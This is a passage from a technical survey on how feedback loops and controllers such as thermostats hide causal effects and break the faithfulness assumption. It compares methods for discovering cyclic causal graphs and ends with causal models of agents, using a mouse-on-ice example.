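Even the sign of the remaining correlation is unreliable. Suppose the heater's response is H = −c(d + n)/b, where c = 1 gives the thermostat above. A simpler thermostat, which makes the heat proportional to the reading, has a c slightly below 1. The temperature is then (1 − c)d − cn.

| c | Correlation of H and T | Standard deviation of T |
|---|---|---|
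| 0.95 | −0.38 | 0.107 |
| 0.99 | 0 | 0.0995 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.100 |
| 1.05 | 0.52 | 0.116 |

The room's temperature is steadiest when c = 1/1.01 ≈ 0.99, and at exactly that value the heater's output and the temperature are uncorrelated. They must be uncorrelated there because otherwise the thermostat could make the temperature steadier still by responding a little more or a little less.

Economists call this problem Friedman's thermostat. Friedman (2003), in *The Fed's Thermostat*, compared US inflation before the mid-1980s to the temperature of a room without a thermostat, and inflation since then to that of a room with a reasonably good one. The Federal Reserve held money growth to 3.2% a year when the velocity of money (how often each dollar changes hands) rose, and let it increase to 7.5% when velocity fell. Inflation stayed low throughout. Friedman meant this as praise for the central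 bank, but it also implies that if money growth offsets velocity, the data may show no relation between money and inflation even though money growth affects inflation.

The economist Nick Rowe, in a blog post that Washington Monthly quotes, imagines a passenger who knows nothing about cars watching a driver hold a steady speed on a hilly road. If the driver does this well, the speed is uncorrelated with both the pedal and the hills. Rowe adds, in a passage that the blogger Patrick Durusau reproduces, that the remaining changes in speed come from things the driver didn't forecast, such as gusts of wind. A driver who underestimates the hills creates a correlation with the wrong sign, as the heater does when c = 0.95.

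### Kennaway's controllers

Kennaway (2015), in *When causation does not imply correlation*, argues that control systems violate faithfulness robustly, so neither more data nor different parameters would help. In his first simulation, a controller acts to keep a variable at zero while a random disturbance pushes the variable away. The disturbance takes about a second to change much, and the controller reacts within about a hundredth of a second. Over 1,000 seconds, the controller's output has a correlation of −0.999 with the disturbance, which the controller doesn't sense, and 0.002 with the controlled variable, which the controller senses and affects.

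This controller has no sensing error. The controlled variable moves only because the controller needs a moment to catch up, and the zero correlation has a different explanation. The output changes at a rate of −100 times the controlled variable, so the controlled variable is proportional to the output's rate of change. For any smooth quantity x, the average of x times its rate of change over a period is

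(x² at the end − x² at the start) / (2 × length of the period)

If x stays within bounds, this tends to zero as the period gets longer, so x is uncorrelated with its own rate of change. The argument holds however fast the disturbances change. Kennaway also tried disturbances ten times faster than the controller's reactions, so the system never settled. Most of the correlations changed, but the one between the output and the controlled variable was still zero.

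Subtler measures of dependence than correlation don't necessarily help either. The voltage across a capacitor determines the current through it, since the current is proportional to the voltage's rate of change. But if the voltage varies randomly and the samples are too far apart for one voltage reading to help predict the next, the readings of voltage and current are close to independent by any measure, and only faster sampling reveals the connection.

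Kennaway concludes that no causal method that requires faithfulness applies to such systems. This seems right for methods that use only information about which variables are dependent, but it does not settle whether methods that use experiments or start from a known graph can work.

### Cancellations that aren't accidents

The standard defence of faithfulness is that exact cancellation has probability zero. With the response H = −c(d + n)/b, the weather and the temperature are independent only if c is exactly 1, and a c drawn at random from a continuous range has probability zero of being exactly 1. Spirtes and colleagues proved a general version of this for linear Gaussian models in 1993, and Meek did so for discrete models in 1995. *Are Bayesian networks typically faithful?* (Boeken, Forré and Mooij, 2024) extends the idea to acyclic models of every kind by proving that the faithful distributions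 for a graph form a dense, open set. This means that an arbitrarily small change can make an unfaithful distribution faithful, and that a faithful one stays faithful under any small enough change.

These theorems are correct, but they don't show how often real systems are unfaithful. *A causation coefficient and taxonomy of correlation/causation relationships* (2017) states that the probability-zero result assumes the parameters vary continuously and independently of each other. A thermostat violates that assumption because the heater's response depends on b. The thermostat keeps adjusting until the heat offsets the weather, so it reaches c = 1 for every positive b. If we draw b and the thermostat's speed of adjustment at random, weather and temperature are independent with probability 1. Boeken and colleagues themselves use a thermostat as their realistic example of an unfaithful model,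 in which someone opens a window and the heating exactly offsets the cold air.

Real control is never perfect, and *Regression, Thermostats, Causal Inference* (2021), a set of class exercises, notes that a slight miscalibration ends the exact cancellation. With c = 0.999, the model is technically faithful, but the correlation between weather and temperature is only 0.01, so detecting it would again take about 38,000 days. The exercises also have students discuss the claim that "Feedback is a mechanism for persistently violating faithfulness". Near-cancellations also occur without a controller. *A Weaker Faithfulness Assumption based on Triple Interactions* (2020) cites a 2013 result by Uhler and colleagues that apparent violations are surprisingly common in finite samples.

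### Perfect adaptation

Like the outflow of the earlier bathtub, the room's temperature responds to a lasting change and then returns to its old value, which is called perfect adaptation. Kennaway doesn't count a bathtub as a control system, but its outflow hides the effect of the drain just as well, so a system can hide an effect without having a target or a sensor.

Blom and Mooij find perfect adaptation in a model of viral infection too. The immune response E grows at the rate (aI − m)E, where I is the number of infected cells and a and m are constants. At equilibrium, I must equal m/a. If the body produces more of the cells that the virus attacks, infections rise for a while, but the immune response then grows until I returns to m/a. Data from patients at equilibrium would show no relation between how fast the body produces these cells and how many are infected.

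Simon's causal ordering shows what someone would learn from such data. In the thermostat, the equation T + n = 0 contains only one unknown, so it determines T. The equation T = bH + d then determines H. The resulting graph is

T → H ← d

This graph implies that temperature and weather are independent, as they are in the data. A method that learns graphs from independences would therefore return it, even though it shows the heater having no effect on the temperature. With c = 1/1.01, the heater and the temperature are independent instead, and the method would return H → d ← T, in which the heater and the room temperature affect the weather. That graph is obviously wrong for a house, but a similar error might be hard to spot in a set of unfamiliar proteins.

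Kennaway says that in his examples the data are always faithful to some causal graph but never to the real one. Blom and Mooij view the equilibrium graph more favorably, as a correct description of the independences that must be interpreted causally with care. For the thermostat, the order T → H ← d predicts the lasting effects of changes that leave the thermostat working. For instance, colder weather raises the heater's output but has no lasting effect on the temperature. Like the model of the movable piston, it fails when someone changes the arrangement, in this case by disconnecting the thermostat and setting the heater by hand.

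Blom and Mooij also examined a well-known set of measurements of proteins in individual cells. In the usual account, a protein called RAF activates MEK, which activates ERK. Yet the data show no clear dependence between MEK and ERK. A drug that inhibits MEK also raised the amounts of active RAF and MEK, which the chain RAF → MEK → ERK can't explain. A model with feedback from ERK to the start of the chain and perfect adaptation predicts both increases. In simulations of that model, a simple discovery algorithm reversed the first arrow, giving MEK as a cause of RAF.

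The evidence that these cells adapt perfectly is weaker. Like the simple chain, the feedback model wrongly predicts that MEK and ERK are dependent, and the pattern that would reverse the arrow didn't pass a statistical test in the real data. Blom and Mooij don't claim that their model is realistic, and they conclude that the causal structure of this pathway is far from understood.

### Do weaker assumptions survive?

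Researchers have proposed several versions of faithfulness, some weaker than the original. Most were defined for acyclic graphs, so suppose the heater reads an outdoor thermometer with error n instead of measuring the room's temperature. The formulas for H and T are the same as before, and so are the data, but the graph is now acyclic, with arrows d → H, H → T and d → T.

| Assumption | What it requires | With the thermostat |
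|---|---|---|
| d-faithfulness | Every independence in the data corresponds to a d-separation | Fails, because d and T are independent |
| σ-faithfulness | Every independence corresponds to a σ-separation | Fails for the same reason |
| Adjacency faithfulness | Variables joined by an arrow are dependent, whichever other variables we know | Fails for d and T |
| Orientation faithfulness | If X and Z are each joined to Y but not to each other, they are dependent given any set that includes Y (if Y is a collider) or leaves it out (if not) | Fails once the data include something the temperature affects |
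| Triangle faithfulness | The same, for three variables that are all joined to each other | Fails for d, H and T |
| Strong faithfulness | Every dependence the graph allows is larger than some fixed minimum | Fails even if control is only nearly perfect |
| Frugality | No graph with fewer arrows fits the independences in the data | Fails, because T → H ← d has one arrow fewer |

In cyclic graphs, σ-faithfulness is a stronger assumption than d-faithfulness because σ-separation is stricter than d-separation. Linear loops like the earlier four-variable one violate σ-faithfulness even without a controller.

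The thermostat violates orientation faithfulness if the extra variable is the number of jumpers people wear indoors, which depends on T. Weather and jumpers have no arrow between them, and T lies between them as a non-collider, so they should be dependent when we don't know T, but the thermostat makes them independent.

The weaker conditions were meant as a fallback. Zhang and Spirtes showed in 2008 that standard methods need only adjacency and orientation faithfulness. If adjacency faithfulness holds, a failure of orientation faithfulness is detectable from the data, and if triangle faithfulness holds, so is a failure of adjacency faithfulness. The thermostat also violates triangle faithfulness, so its violations can go undetected. Kennaway found that one of his controllers violates it too, since six of the twelve correlations that triangle faithfulness requires to be nonzero were zero.

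Strong faithfulness is an assumption meant to deal with finite samples. Ni explains that recovering a graph reliably often requires associations to be at least a certain distance from zero, not just nonzero. This makes the assumption easier to violate, and better control makes violations more likely by pushing associations closer to zero. *Causal Discovery Grounding and the Naturalness Assumption* (2026) proposes replacing exact independence tests with quantitative criteria when the standard assumptions fail. These criteria might help when effects partly cancel, but a good controller leaves very little association to measure.

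Ni notes that choosing the sparsest graph that fits the data can work in some cases where faithfulness fails. It doesn't work here because the cancellation makes a simpler, incorrect graph fit the data.

### When nobody measures the whole disturbance

An analyst who knows the graph and measures d can recover the correct coefficients, b and 1, by regressing T on both H and d. *Regression, Thermostats, Causal Inference* makes this point and adds that the method works only if control is imperfect. If n were always zero, H would be an exact multiple of d and no regression could separate their effects.

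But d includes draughts, visitors, cooking and sunshine as well as the outdoor temperature. Suppose that the analyst measures only part of it, and that the rest is independent of that part. The estimated effect of the heater is then:

| Share of the variance of d that the analyst measures | Estimated effect of one unit of heat |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.01b |
| 90% | 0.09b |
| 99% | 0.50b |
| 99.9% | 0.91b |
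| 100% | b |

Even measuring 90% of the disturbance still misses 91% of the effect here. For an accurate estimate, the unmeasured part has to be small compared with the sensing error, not just with the whole disturbance, so a more accurate thermostat makes the estimates worse. The same problem occurs in one of Kennaway's simulations, where the controlled variable equals the output plus the disturbance. When he leaves out a tenth of the disturbance's variance, the correlation between the sum and the controlled variable falls from 1 to 0.13.

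*The Robustness of Differentiable Causal Discovery in Misspecified Scenarios* (2025) says that real data inevitably violate causal sufficiency, because nobody can observe every variable. Here, whether leaving the weather, d, unmeasured violates causal sufficiency depends on what the heater reads. If the heater reads an outdoor thermometer, d is a hidden common cause, because the weather directly affects both the heater and the room. If the heater reads the room temperature, the weather affects it only through T, so d is the noise term for T in the cyclic model and causal sufficiency holds. The data on H and T are the same in both cases.

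Giving up causal sufficiency doesn't solve the problem, because methods that allow hidden common causes usually still assume faithfulness. If the heater and the temperature look independent, a researcher using these methods will conclude that neither affects the other and that nothing affects both.

### Randomising the heater and moving the set point

The direct solution is to disconnect the thermostat and set the heater at random. H is then independent of d, so the slope of T on H is b, even if nobody measures the weather. If the random settings vary as much as the thermostat's did, the correlation between heater and temperature rises from 0.10 to 0.71. But the room's temperature is no longer controlled during the experiment.

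Adding random amounts of heat while the thermostat is running doesn't work in the same way, because the thermostat turns the heater down by whatever the extra source supplies. Once the room settles, T is again −n. To see the effect of the added heat, an experimenter would have to measure the temperature before the thermostat reacts.

A gentler option is to leave the thermostat connected and move its set point, the target temperature. If the target is r, the room settles at

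T = r − n

H = (r − d − n)/b

Raising the target r by one degree raises T by 1 and H by 1/b, so dividing the first effect by the second gives b. The experimenter should choose r at random, because a household that raises the target on cold days would make r depend on d. Once b is known, the unmeasured disturbance for each day is d = T − bH.

Regressing T on H would still give the wrong answer. If r has a standard deviation of 1, the correlation is 0.71, the same as with a randomised heater, but the slope is only 0.50b. Kennaway's simulation with a varying target gives a similar correlation, 0.72. In that simulation, the output is uncorrelated with the difference between the target and the controlled variable, although only this difference drives the output.

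Intervening on the temperature itself is harder. Kennaway notes that an intervention either overpowers the controller, which puts it in a state it would never normally reach, or merely adds another disturbance for it to cancel. If someone holds the room below the thermostat's target, the heater's output rises to its maximum. If someone instead puts a candle next to the thermostat, the thermostat turns the heating down and the rest of the room gets colder, which would puzzle anyone who didn't know the thermostat was there.

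*Relaxing Faithfulness with Intervention-Only Causal Discovery* (2026) argues that experiments should take precedence over tests of independence. It proposes a weaker assumption, intervention-immediacy faithfulness, which allows effects to cancel but still lets researchers identify the causal structure from hard interventions. In the thermostat example, changing the weather alone has no lasting effect on the room's temperature, so researchers must also hold the heater fixed to see the weather's effect.

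An intervention that has little effect can also be evidence of a controller. In the psychologist William Powers's Test for the Controlled Variable, an experimenter disturbs a variable in a way that would change it if nothing were controlling it. If the variable barely moves, something may be controlling it, and anything that changed to oppose the disturbance may be the controller's output. The disturbance has to be small and slow enough for the controller to counteract.

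## How can feedback loops be discovered from data and experiments?

Even when no controller masks its own effects, several graphs usually fit the same data, some with loops and some without. A discovery method needs assumptions to choose between them. Some methods assume faithfulness and use only information about which variables are independent. Others assume linear equations with non-Gaussian noise, and still others use experiments.

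### Finding a loop from independences

Richardson (1996), in *A Discovery Algorithm for Directed Cyclic Graphs*, gave the first algorithm that learns cyclic graphs from independences. It assumes faithfulness, causal sufficiency and the validity of d-separation, so it suits linear models. Take the linear version of the earlier four-variable loop:

X₁ → X₃ ⇄ X₄ ← X₂

The algorithm works as follows:

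1. Draw a line between every two variables. Then remove the line between any two that are independent, either on their own or given some of their neighbours. X₁ and X₂ are independent on their own, so they lose their line. The other five lines stay.
2. Find each variable with lines to two others that have no line between them. X₃ has lines to X₁ and X₂, which are independent when X₃ is unknown. It follows that X₃ isn't a cause of either, even indirectly. The same is true of X₄.
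3. Look for a set that contains X₃ and still makes X₁ and X₂ independent. The set {X₃, X₄} does. In an acyclic graph no such set could exist, because X₃ would be a collider between X₁ and X₂.
4. The set works only if it includes X₄, which implies that X₄ is a cause of X₃. By the same argument, X₃ is a cause of X₄, so the two form a loop.

Two further steps add directions in larger graphs but do nothing here.

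The output is a partial ancestral graph, which records features that all graphs with these independences share. Only two graphs have the independences in this example. The second one crosses the outside arrows, so that X₁ affects X₄ and X₂ affects X₃. One can get it by solving each of the loop's equations for the other variable. With the earlier coefficients of 0.5 and 0.8, this gives

X₄ = 2X₃ − 2X₁ − 2e₃

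X₃ = 1.25X₄ − 1.25X₂ − 1.25e₄

Both graphs contain the loop, and X₁ and X₂ influence X₃ and X₄ in both. But we can't tell from the data whether having a friend who races acts directly on a user's interest or on the recommendations.

When each variable has few neighbours in the graph, the number of tests grows only polynomially with the number of variables. The algorithm distinguishes any two graphs that imply different independences, but its output may omit some features shared by all graphs that imply the same independences.

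### When the equations aren't linear

Step 3 relied on X₁ and X₂ being independent given X₃ and X₄. In a nonlinear loop, this conditional independence may fail, as in Spirtes's example. The only remaining independence is then the unconditional one between X₁ and X₂. An acyclic graph in which X₁ and X₂ each affect both X₃ and X₄, and X₃ affects X₄, also implies only that independence.

*Constraint-based Causal Discovery for Non-Linear Structural Causal Models with Cycles* (Forré and Mooij, 2018) uses σ-separation instead of d-separation. Its method also allows for independence tests that contradict each other, as tests on limited data often do. Each test gets the weight log p − log α, where p is its p-value and α is a threshold such as 0.01. At that threshold, a p-value of 0.5 counts 3.9 in favour of independence, and a p-value of one in a billion counts 16.1 against it. A solver then searches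 for the graph that contradicts the smallest total weight of test results. To judge a single arrow, the method compares the smallest total among graphs that include the arrow with the smallest total among graphs that don't.

The method allows hidden common causes and can combine data from several experiments. However, *Constraint-Based Causal Discovery using Partial Ancestral Graphs in the presence of Cycles* (Mooij and Claassen, 2020) reports that it is limited in practice to about five to seven variables because there are so many possible graphs. Each pair of variables can have an arrow in either direction, a double-headed arrow, any combination of these, or none, so seven variables allow 8²¹ graphs, or about nine quintillion.

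Mooij and Claassen found that a much faster algorithm, Fast Causal Inference (FCI), also gives correct output for simple SCMs with loops if they satisfy σ-faithfulness. Researchers designed FCI in the 1990s for acyclic graphs with hidden common causes. Like Richardson's algorithm, it starts with a line between every two variables, removes lines when it finds independences, and then adds arrowheads. It can handle hundreds or even thousands of variables if the graph has few enough arrows.

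The proof uses acyclifications, which are acyclic graphs that imply the same independences as a given cyclic graph. FCI uses only independences, so it returns the same output for the cyclic graph and all its acyclifications. One variable causes another, directly or indirectly, in the cyclic graph exactly when it does so in at least one acyclification. Whatever FCI correctly reports about all the acyclifications is therefore also true of the cyclic graph.

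For the same reason, FCI can rule out that two variables are in the same loop but can never confirm that they are. In FCI's output, members of a loop always have matching edges to every variable outside it, so two variables whose edges differ can't share a loop. But if their edges match, some equivalent graphs put them in the same loop and others don't.

Whether independences can confirm a loop therefore depends on the equations. Mooij and Claassen note that σ-faithfulness excludes linear and discrete models, which often have extra independences like the one in step 3. For nonlinear models, Forré and Mooij believe σ-faithfulness typically holds. Their simulations showed the dependences it requires, but they have no proof.

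### Using the shape of the noise

Independences reveal almost nothing about the two-variable recommender, because X and A are simply dependent. If the noise isn't Gaussian, the data contain more information. Regressing A on X gives a slope of 1.04, and

X = 1.67e_X + 0.83e_A

A − 1.04X = −0.4e_X + 0.8e_A

The second line is the residual, the part of A that the regression doesn't explain. It is uncorrelated with X, as residuals always are, but both lines contain both noise terms. By the Darmois–Skitovich theorem, which Ni applies to acyclic graphs, X and the residual can be independent only if both noise terms are Gaussian. If X affected A without any feedback, the residual would be e_A alone and independent of X. Unless both noise terms are Gaussian, regressing X on A also leaves a dependent residual, so neither one-way arrow fits. If there is no hidden common cause, X and A must then be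 in a loop.

Lacerda, Spirtes and colleagues (2008), in *Discovering Cyclic Causal Models by Independent Components Analysis*, use this information to learn whole graphs. Independent component analysis (ICA) is a general technique for separating mixed signals, such as several voices that several microphones pick up together. In the recommender, it looks for combinations of X and A that are independent of each other. It finds X − 0.5A and A − 0.8X, which are the two noise terms, but can't determine their order or scale. As a result, one doesn't know which combination came from which variable's equation, and two models fit equally well:

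| | Effect of A on X | Effect of X on A | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| True model | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Equations swapped | 1.25 | 2 | 2.5 |

Lacerda and colleagues choose the model whose variables would settle to fixed values if they were updated in steps. For a two-variable loop, the product of the two effects must be between −1 and 1. Here that rule gives the right answer.

It can fail badly for a controller. Suppose that one unit of heat warms a room by one degree, so T = H + d, and that a thermostat sets H = −19(T + n). This is the proportional thermostat with c = 0.95 from the earlier table. The product is −19, but the room still settles if the heater adjusts gradually. Swapping the equations gives

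T = −H/19 − n

H = T − d

with a product of only −1/19. The rule therefore selects the swapped model, in which heating cools the room slightly, and more data wouldn't correct the error.

*cyclinbayes* (Lee, Wong and Ni, 2026) presents software for estimating uncertainty about a causal graph. The software fits linear non-Gaussian models with loops and returns a probability for each arrow and for combinations of arrows, such as a complete loop. The paper doesn't test the software's accuracy.

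### Merging each loop into one group

Larger loops can have more possible assignments of equations to variables. Lacerda and colleagues give an example with five variables:

X₁ → X₂ → X₃ → X₄ → X₂, and X₂ → X₅

An equally good model reverses the loop to X₂ → X₄ → X₃ → X₂ and makes the arrow from X₁ point to X₄ instead. In the worst case, the number of assignments to check grows like the factorial of the number of variables, which for ten variables is 3.6 million.

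Madaleno, Pereira and Markham (2026), in *Coarsening Linear Non-Gaussian Causal Models with Cycles*, avoid this search by learning only what all the models agree on. They treat each strongly connected component as a single group and draw an arrow between two groups if any member of the first directly affects a member of the second. The result, known as the condensation, is always acyclic. In the example it is

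{X₁} → {X₂, X₃, X₄} → {X₅}

They prove that every model with the same distribution has the same condensation, provided that at most one noise term is Gaussian and there are no hidden common causes. Their algorithm has five steps:

1. Run ICA to find the independent combinations.
2. Assign each combination to a variable that appears in it, choosing the assignment with the largest product of coefficients.
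3. Rescale the combinations into equations and delete coefficients below a threshold.
4. Find the strongly connected components of the resulting graph.
5. Merge each component into a group and keep the arrows between groups.

The running time, excluding ICA, grows at most with the cube of the number of variables. ICA's running time also depends on the sample size.

The method gains this speed by leaving out the details inside each loop. The recommender's condensation is the single group {X, A}, so one can't use it to predict what happens if someone fixes the recommendations. A condensation would be more useful for a larger system, where one could predict how setting every variable in one group affects later groups.

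The result also depends on the threshold. In the thermostat example, step 2 selects the swapped equations. The threshold of 0.1 that Madaleno and colleagues use in their experiments would then delete the coefficient of 1/19 and leave only T → H, the same false one-way graph that independence tests can produce for a good thermostat. With enough data, a lower threshold would preserve the loop, but stronger control makes the coefficient even smaller.

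Madaleno and colleagues tested the method on simulated data. In the first test, each system had ten variables and three to five loops, and the sample size ranged from 50 to 100,000. They used the adjusted Rand index to measure how well the groups matched the true ones. This index is 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for random groups. They used the F1 score for arrows, which is 1 if a method finds every true arrow and no false ones. With enough data, both scores approached 1 for the condensation. The F1 score for the full graph approached 1 only when the true system met the stability rule.

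A second test used 20, 50 or 100 variables and ten loops. The F1 score for arrows between groups levelled off at 10,000 samples, but matching the groups took up to 100,000. A competing method scored below 0.3 on arrows with 50 or 100 variables. However, it assumes that loops don't overlap, and at those sizes they did. The comparison is therefore weak evidence of how the two methods would perform on separate loops.

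### What allowing for loops costs in data

Oh, Han and Park (2026), in *The Statistical Cost of Causal Discovery with Feedback*, published in September, ask how much data any method would need to recover the condensation exactly. Let p be the number of variables, s the size of the largest loop, and d the largest number of outside variables that directly affect any one group. For linear models with non-Gaussian noise, the necessary sample size is at least proportional to

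s log(ep/s) + d log(ep/d)

where e is about 2.718. The second term is the cost of finding each group's outside causes, which an acyclic graph also has. The first is the cost of working out which variables are in a loop together, and it remains even if no group affects another.

The bound shows how the required sample size grows, though it doesn't give an exact number. With 50 variables, loops of two variables and one outside cause per group, the expression equals 13.3. Increasing the number of variables to 1,000 raises it to 22.3, while increasing the loop size to ten raises it to 31.0. Large loops can therefore increase the required sample size more than large graphs do.

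Oh and colleagues also present an algorithm, BlockExo, whose data requirement grows in the same way under suitable conditions. It extends the residual test from the recommender example to groups of variables. The algorithm regresses the other variables on a candidate group and checks whether the residuals are independent of the group. If they are, no variable outside the group affects it. The smallest groups that pass are the loops and single variables at the top of the graph. BlockExo then removes the effects of the groups it has found and repeats the search among the remaining variables. The smallest set of earlier variables needed for this correction consists of the new group's direct outside causes.

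In simulations with 50 variables, Oh and colleagues counted how often each method recovered the entire condensation without error in 20 attempts. They ran Madaleno and colleagues' method with two thresholds. The table shows the results for the higher one, 0.2, with at most one outside cause per group:

| Loops | Samples | BlockExo | Madaleno and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate pairs | 384 | 20 of 20 | 12 of 20 |
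| Overlapping pairs | 512 | 20 of 20 | 13 of 20 |

With up to two outside causes and overlapping loops, both methods succeeded every time at 768 samples. BlockExo was slower, with median running times of 8 to 34 seconds. It was also given upper limits on the loop size and the number of outside causes, and its search takes much longer as these limits increase.

These sample sizes are far smaller than the 10,000 to 100,000 in Madaleno and colleagues' larger test, but the graphs were simpler. BlockExo's guarantee also needs about four times as much data if the smallest dependence it must detect is half as large. A good thermostat makes this dependence very small, because the variation left in the room's temperature comes almost entirely from sensing error. The temperature therefore nearly passes the test for a variable that nothing else affects.

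All of these non-Gaussian methods assume causal sufficiency. If the Tour de France raised both interest and recommendations, the residual test would fail in both directions even without feedback, and the methods would falsely detect a loop.

### Randomising variables in a linear system

Experiments can determine what happens inside a loop even with hidden common causes. Antti Hyttinen, Frederick Eberhardt and Patrik Hoyer developed a method for linear systems in 2012, known as LLC. To see how it works, add the time a user spends on the service, S, to the recommender:

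X = 0.5A + 0.2S + e_X

A = 0.8X + e_A

S = X + 0.3A + e_S

If someone randomises A, each extra unit raises X by 0.7 and S by 1. The effect on X combines a direct effect, a, with an indirect one through S. Writing s for the direct effect of S on X, we have

0.7 = a + 1 × s

If someone randomises S instead, each extra unit raises X by 0.333 and A by 0.267, so

0.333 = s + 0.267a

The solution is a = 0.5 and s = 0.2, the true direct effects. LLC sets up such equations for every variable and solves them. Hidden common causes don't bias the measured effects, because they can't influence a randomised variable. Once the direct effects are known, correlations between the noise terms show which variables share hidden causes.

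LLC doesn't assume faithfulness, so it can work even when effects cancel out. However, for each possible cause-effect pair, it needs an experiment that randomises the cause but not the effect. It also requires knowing which variables each experiment randomised.

### Shifts with unknown targets

BACKSHIFT, which Dominik Rothenhäusler and colleagues introduced in 2015, can be used without knowing what each experiment changed. It uses shift interventions, which add something to a variable without cutting it off from its causes. Suppose that, in the original recommender, random events add noise with a variance of 1 to users' interest, X, for a month. The loop passes this variation to the recommendations, A. The variance of X rises by 2.78, its covariance with A by 2.22 and the variance of A by 1.78.

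The ordinary noise cancels out of these changes, even if hidden common causes make it correlated. With a for the effect of A on X and b for the effect of X on A, independent shifts always satisfy

b × change in Var(X) − (1 + ab) × change in Cov(X, A) + a × change in Var(A) = 0

Data from one month with shifts fit many values of a and b. A second month, with a different balance of shifts between the two variables, rules out all but the true model and the one with swapped equations. BACKSHIFT then chooses the model with the smaller product, so it would make the same mistake about the thermostat as the stability rule for ICA does.

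### Nonlinear loops and changed rules

*SCOUT* (Turkoglu, Sethuraman and Fekri, May 2026) extends this approach to nonlinear systems and other soft interventions, again with unknown targets. It uses neural networks to represent how each variable depends on its causes. For any proposed graph, it subtracts each variable's predicted value from its actual value to get the noise, and a second set of networks learns the noise's distribution. It then calculates the probability of the data, including a factor for how much the loop spreads the values out, like the |1 − x₁x₂| in Spirtes's model.

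Training jointly adjusts the networks, the arrows and the list of variables that each experiment changed. It tries to make the data as probable as possible, with a penalty for each arrow and each changed variable. Turkoglu and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data and perfect optimisation, this training identifies the changed variables and the graph, up to graphs that the experiments can't distinguish. The proof assumes causal sufficiency and several other conditions.

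To guarantee a unique solution, SCOUT also requires the equations to be contractive, meaning that applying them to any two different sets of values brings those sets closer together. The original recommender meets this condition, but the thermostat doesn't, because a small change in temperature changes the heater's output 19 times as much.

Turkoglu and colleagues simulated nonlinear systems with ten variables, using ten experiments that each changed one variable and produced 1,000 samples. They measured accuracy by the area under the precision–recall curve, which is 1 for perfect answers. For the changed variables, random guessing would score about 0.1. The table gives the range of average scores across three types of noise:

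| What the experiment changed | SCOUT | BACKSHIFT |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the noise | 1.00 | 0.86–0.96 |
| Size of the noise | 0.98–1.00 | 1.00 |
| The rule itself | 0.26–0.61 | 0.26–0.42 |

SCOUT also recovered the graph almost perfectly in eight of the nine settings. In the ninth, which combined a changed rule with Gaussian noise, it did about as well as the older methods. With 70 variables and shifted averages, it identified every target, while BACKSHIFT scored at most 0.03.

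The comparison favours SCOUT because the systems were nonlinear, while BACKSHIFT and LLC assume linear equations. The results for changed rules matter most for agents, since retraining a recommender changes its decision rule rather than its noise. SCOUT was least reliable when rules changed, even though the experiments made a drastic change by reversing the rule's sign.

Tests on real data are harder to interpret. Turkoglu and colleagues tested SCOUT on 61 genes from a dataset of 218,331 melanoma cells in which experimenters had altered individual genes. It predicted held-out data better than the methods they could compare it with, but nobody knows the true graph. In a realistic simulation of ten genes, SCOUT scored 0.98 for identifying the altered genes, against 0.43 for BACKSHIFT. It recovered the graph better than the older methods did, but not perfectly. Madaleno and colleagues know of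 no public dataset from a cyclic system with an accepted true graph, so the evidence that these methods find the right loops comes mainly from simulations.

### The methods compared

| Method | Main assumptions | Data needed | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Richardson | Valid d-separation, faithfulness, causal sufficiency | Observations | Features that all equivalent graphs share, sometimes including a loop |
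| Forré and Mooij | σ-faithfulness | Observations or hard interventions, for about 5–7 variables | Best-fitting graphs and a confidence score for each feature |
| FCI, with Mooij and Claassen's proof | Simple SCM, σ-faithfulness | Observations | Some causes and non-causes, and pairs that can't be in a loop |
| Lacerda and colleagues | Linear equations, non-Gaussian noise, causal sufficiency | Observations | All graphs that fit, or one that meets the stability rule |
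| Madaleno and colleagues | Linear equations, non-Gaussian noise, causal sufficiency | Observations | Acyclic graph of groups |
| BlockExo | The same, plus limits on loop size and outside causes | Observations | Acyclic graph of groups |
| LLC | Linear equations | Randomised experiments with known targets | Direct effects and signs of hidden common causes |
| BACKSHIFT | Linear equations, independent shifts, a small enough loop product | Several datasets with different shifts | Direct effects and the shifted variables |
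| SCOUT | Contractive equations, causal sufficiency | Soft interventions with unknown targets | Graph, up to equivalence, and the changed variables |

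## Where do cycles appear in causal models of agents?

A recommender's decision rule affects how users respond, and retraining makes the rule depend on those responses. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) represents such rules as separate variables. In its models, cycles can form among the rules that determine events such as choices and outcomes, but not among the events themselves.

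### A mouse on ice

The smallest example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. The mouse decides to go left or right (D), but the floor is icy, so its final position (X) matches its choice with probability p = 0.75 and is the opposite side otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9 and on the left otherwise. The mouse's utility (U) is 1 if it gets the cheese and 0 if it doesn't. The graph of events is D → X → U.

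If the mouse goes right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, so it should go right. If someone lowers q to 0.1 and the mouse finds out, it should go left. It should also go left if the ice gets so slippery that p falls to 0.25. If both happen, it should go right again.

Unlike the graph of events, a mechanised causal graph shows that the mouse would adapt in this way. It adds a mechanism variable for each event, with an arrow to that event. M_D is the mouse's decision rule, M_X is the value of p and M_U is the value of q. Two more arrows, M_X → M_D and M_U → M_D, show that the mouse's rule responds to the ice and to the cheese. These two arrows run against the order of events, since the mouse decides before it slips or eats. The graph still has no cycle, because only the mouse's decision responds to its rule.

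Wentworth had described agents similarly in a 2020 post, *(A → B) → A in Causal DAGs*. An agent chooses its action A using a model of how A leads to a result B. The action therefore depends on the agent's model of later events, not the events themselves, so no arrow has to point back in time. In his example, an agent can invest up to a dollar, and the payout depends on how much it invests. If someone fixes the payout in advance, the agent stops investing, because it will get the same payout anyway. A system that just happened to invest the right amount would keep investing it. Wentworth focuses on cases where the agent's model is correct. Kenton and colleagues need a similar assumption, since a mouse that doesn't know the cheese has moved won't change its rule.

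### Finding the agents by experiment

Roughly speaking, Kenton and colleagues call a system an agent if it would adopt a different policy when its actions had different effects. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe reduces the flow of water well, but it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider, so it isn't an agent.

A procedure called leave-one-out discovery finds the arrows. To test for an arrow from W to V, an experimenter fixes all the other variables, sets W to two different values and checks whether the distribution of V changes. The experimenter repeats this for every setting of the other variables and for every ordered pair of variables. Unlike most methods in the previous section, the procedure needs neither faithfulness nor causal sufficiency, but it requires interventions on every variable, including the decision rule.

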